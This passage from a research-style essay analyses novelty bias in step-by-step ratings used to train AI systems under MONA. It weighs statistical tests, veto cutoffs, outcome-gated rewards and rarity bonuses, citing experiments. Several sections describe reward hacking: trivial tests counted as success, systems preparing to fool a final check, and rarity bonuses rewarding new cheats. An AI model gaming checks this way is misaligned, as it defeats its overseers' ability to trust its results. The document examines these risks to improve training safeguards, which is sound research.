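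√(0.125² + 0.141² + 0.15²)/√200 = 0.017

The 95% confidence interval for these 20 raters runs from −0.13 to −0.07. If raters' biases vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, generalising to other raters would add a standard error of 0.1/√20 = 0.022 and widen the interval to between −0.16 and −0.04. If the rater is a single model, the result applies only to that model and its instructions.

The test would take at least 25,600 continuations and 1,600 ratings. A bias of 0.10 may justify a test of this size, because it would cut the odds of an unfamiliar step by about 92% under the formula that links ratings to behaviour, with β at 0.04.

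### Where the test fails

The test doesn't work for tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a research proposal. Someone would have to judge the finished work, and a judge who dislikes unfamiliar steps may also dislike what they lead to. The developer could test the same raters on checkable tasks and assume that any bias carries over, but raters who judge unusual algebra fairly might still penalise unusual research plans.

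A weak check also lets cheating count as success. In MONA's programming experiment, writing trivial tests would have had a high realised value if the developer had counted passing them as success. The system must not be able to influence the check.

The completer may also be too weak to use a good step. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models the beginning of a stronger model's correct reasoning on maths problems that each had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. Even when the borrowed reasoning already contained the answer, models often rejected it and went wrong.

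A good unfamiliar step would look nearly worthless with such a completer. Raters who also gave it a low score would appear accurate, so the test could miss a real bias. A finding of no bias is therefore weak evidence unless the completer can use unfamiliar steps. The developer can try several completers, including stronger ones, or ask experts to finish a sample of the work. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds a second model's estimate of the progress made at each step.

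A completer that ignores the step causes the opposite error. Li and Goyal also took maths problems that 15 models had always solved and interrupted the models with reasoning from an unrelated problem. The models still solved 74.9% on average, so a useless step could have a realised value of 0.75. Raters who marked down a useless unfamiliar step would then look biased. The developer could detect this by running continuations without the step, and could drop the points where no step makes a difference.

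### Giving raters time and explanations

Step ratings are meant to ensure that someone looks at each step and, under MONA, that the system gains nothing by using one step to exploit a later one. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the system can still cheat within a single step, which they consider easier to address. Any correction for novelty bias could weaken this protection.

Giving raters more time may help if they mark unfamiliar steps down because they misread them, but there seems to be no direct test of this with human raters. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9 at finding mistakes in solutions, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. The models also differ in other ways, and the comparison did not cover novelty.

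A developer could randomly give half of the pairs in the test extra rating time. In the invented example, the difference in bias between the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.034, so a fall in the bias from 0.10 to 0.03 would be only just detectable.

Explanations can also make bad steps more persuasive, so the test should include steps with low realised value. If explanations raise the ratings of good unfamiliar steps by 0.07 but those of bad ones by 0.10, they have made raters worse at telling good steps from bad. Limiting explanations to checkable claims would preserve more of the protection that ratings provide against bad steps.

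### Using ratings only as a veto

Raters could reject steps rated below a cutoff and treat all the others as equal. An unfamiliar step rated 0.6 would then count the same as a familiar one rated 0.8. But some bias would remain near the cutoff. Suppose the ratings of equally valuable steps average 0.45 if the steps are unfamiliar and 0.55 if they are familiar, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A cutoff of 0.3 would reject 23% of the unfamiliar steps and 11% of the familiar ones. A cutoff of 0.1 would reject only 4% and 1%, but would let more bad steps through.

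Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested a similar idea on final answers. They trained one model only to avoid its wrong answers and another only to repeat its right ones. On a maths benchmark, the first model solved 75.7% of problems on a single attempt, up from 63.2% before training. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 96.9%, the same as before training, while the second model solved 91.2%.

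When training makes a wrong answer less likely, the lost probability goes to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are. A rare approach therefore stays rare, but it does not become rarer relative to common ones. However, performance in the experiments declined after hundreds of training updates. The penalised answers were also definitely wrong, whereas a veto penalises steps that a rater believes are wrong.

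Giving credit for every step before the first mistake is risky. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this on failed attempts. The method raised success by 3.2 points on tasks whose steps had to follow a fixed order. On a search task, success fell to 0% because the system earned credit for searching but not for committing to an answer. It gave no answer in 96% of attempts.

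A veto still protects against steps that raters recognise as dangerous. It protects less well against steps they don't understand, unless they reject those too, which would bring back much of the penalty on unfamiliar work. A veto also gives the system no reason to prefer a useful step to a merely harmless one, so developers will be tempted to add a reward for the final result.

### Adding outcome checks

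One way to do this is to count ratings only when the final answer is correct. *HaPRL* (2026) uses:

reward = outcome × process rating

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *H²R* (2026) tested a related rule on maths problems. Accuracy was 45.65% when wrong answers earned no points and 39.13% when they could still earn points for their process.

This stops the system from earning points for attractive failures, but it can make a penalty on unfamiliar successes worse. Many training methods, including the one in *HaPRL*, compare attempts at the same problem by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but raters give seven familiar ones 0.80 and an unfamiliar one 0.79. The unfamiliar attempt's adjusted reward is:

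(0.79 − 0.79875)/0.0033 = −2.65

The result would also be −2.65 if the unfamiliar attempt were rated 0.50, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. An outcome reward alone would give all eight attempts an adjusted reward of 0. Differences among the familiar ratings would reduce the effect, but a developer should not assume that a small bias in the ratings will have only a small effect on the adjusted rewards.

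The developer can instead reduce the weight on step ratings as training proceeds. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing system and found that with a fixed weight, process rewards rose but outcomes got worse. With a shrinking weight, the system did about as well on three types of task as one trained only on outcomes, and it improved more on a fourth.

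Outcome checks also need some successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that if nearly every attempt fails, counting ratings only after success removes almost all the reward. Tasks with so few successes are often the ones on which an unfamiliar approach would be most useful.

This correction gives up much of MONA's protection. If the final result affects the reward for earlier steps, the AI system can again earn reward by preparing to fool the final check. A developer could instead keep outcomes out of the reward and use them only to find and replace biased raters. But repeatedly choosing the raters whose approved steps succeed would still favour those who approve successful cheats.

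### Rewarding rare correct solutions

Outcome checks alone may not bring back approaches that training has made rare, since variety also falls under training on final answers. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, therefore gave correct solutions more credit when they used an unusual strategy. For each problem, the system made eight attempts, and a larger model grouped them by strategy while ignoring differences in wording. The researchers then calculated:

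new adjusted reward = old adjusted reward/f^α

Here f is the number of attempts in the group, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose five attempts correctly solve an equation with the quadratic formula, one correctly factorises it and two fail. Each correct attempt starts with an adjusted reward of 0.58. If α is 1, the reward for factorising stays at 0.58, while the reward for each attempt using the formula falls to 0.12.

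On a set of competition problems, the model's score, which summarises success across 1 to 64 attempts, was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.160 with this method. The researchers also checked 20 problems by hand against known human solutions. The trained model found more of the human methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16.

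The formula applies to wrong attempts as well as correct ones, so a wrong attempt loses more when its strategy is rare than when it is common. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by encouraging variety only among correct attempts. The formula also gives no credit for rarity when all eight attempts are correct, because their adjusted rewards are all 0. An approach that the system tries once in 1,000 attempts would appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, so it would seldom get the extra credit. Rarity among the system's own attempts also isn't the same as novelty, because a particular system might rarely use a textbook method.

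This correction reduces safety more than the others do. It restores the incentive to fool the final check. A new way of fooling the check will be rare at first, so the method would give it extra credit. The risk is smallest when the check is a formal proof and the system cannot affect anything else.
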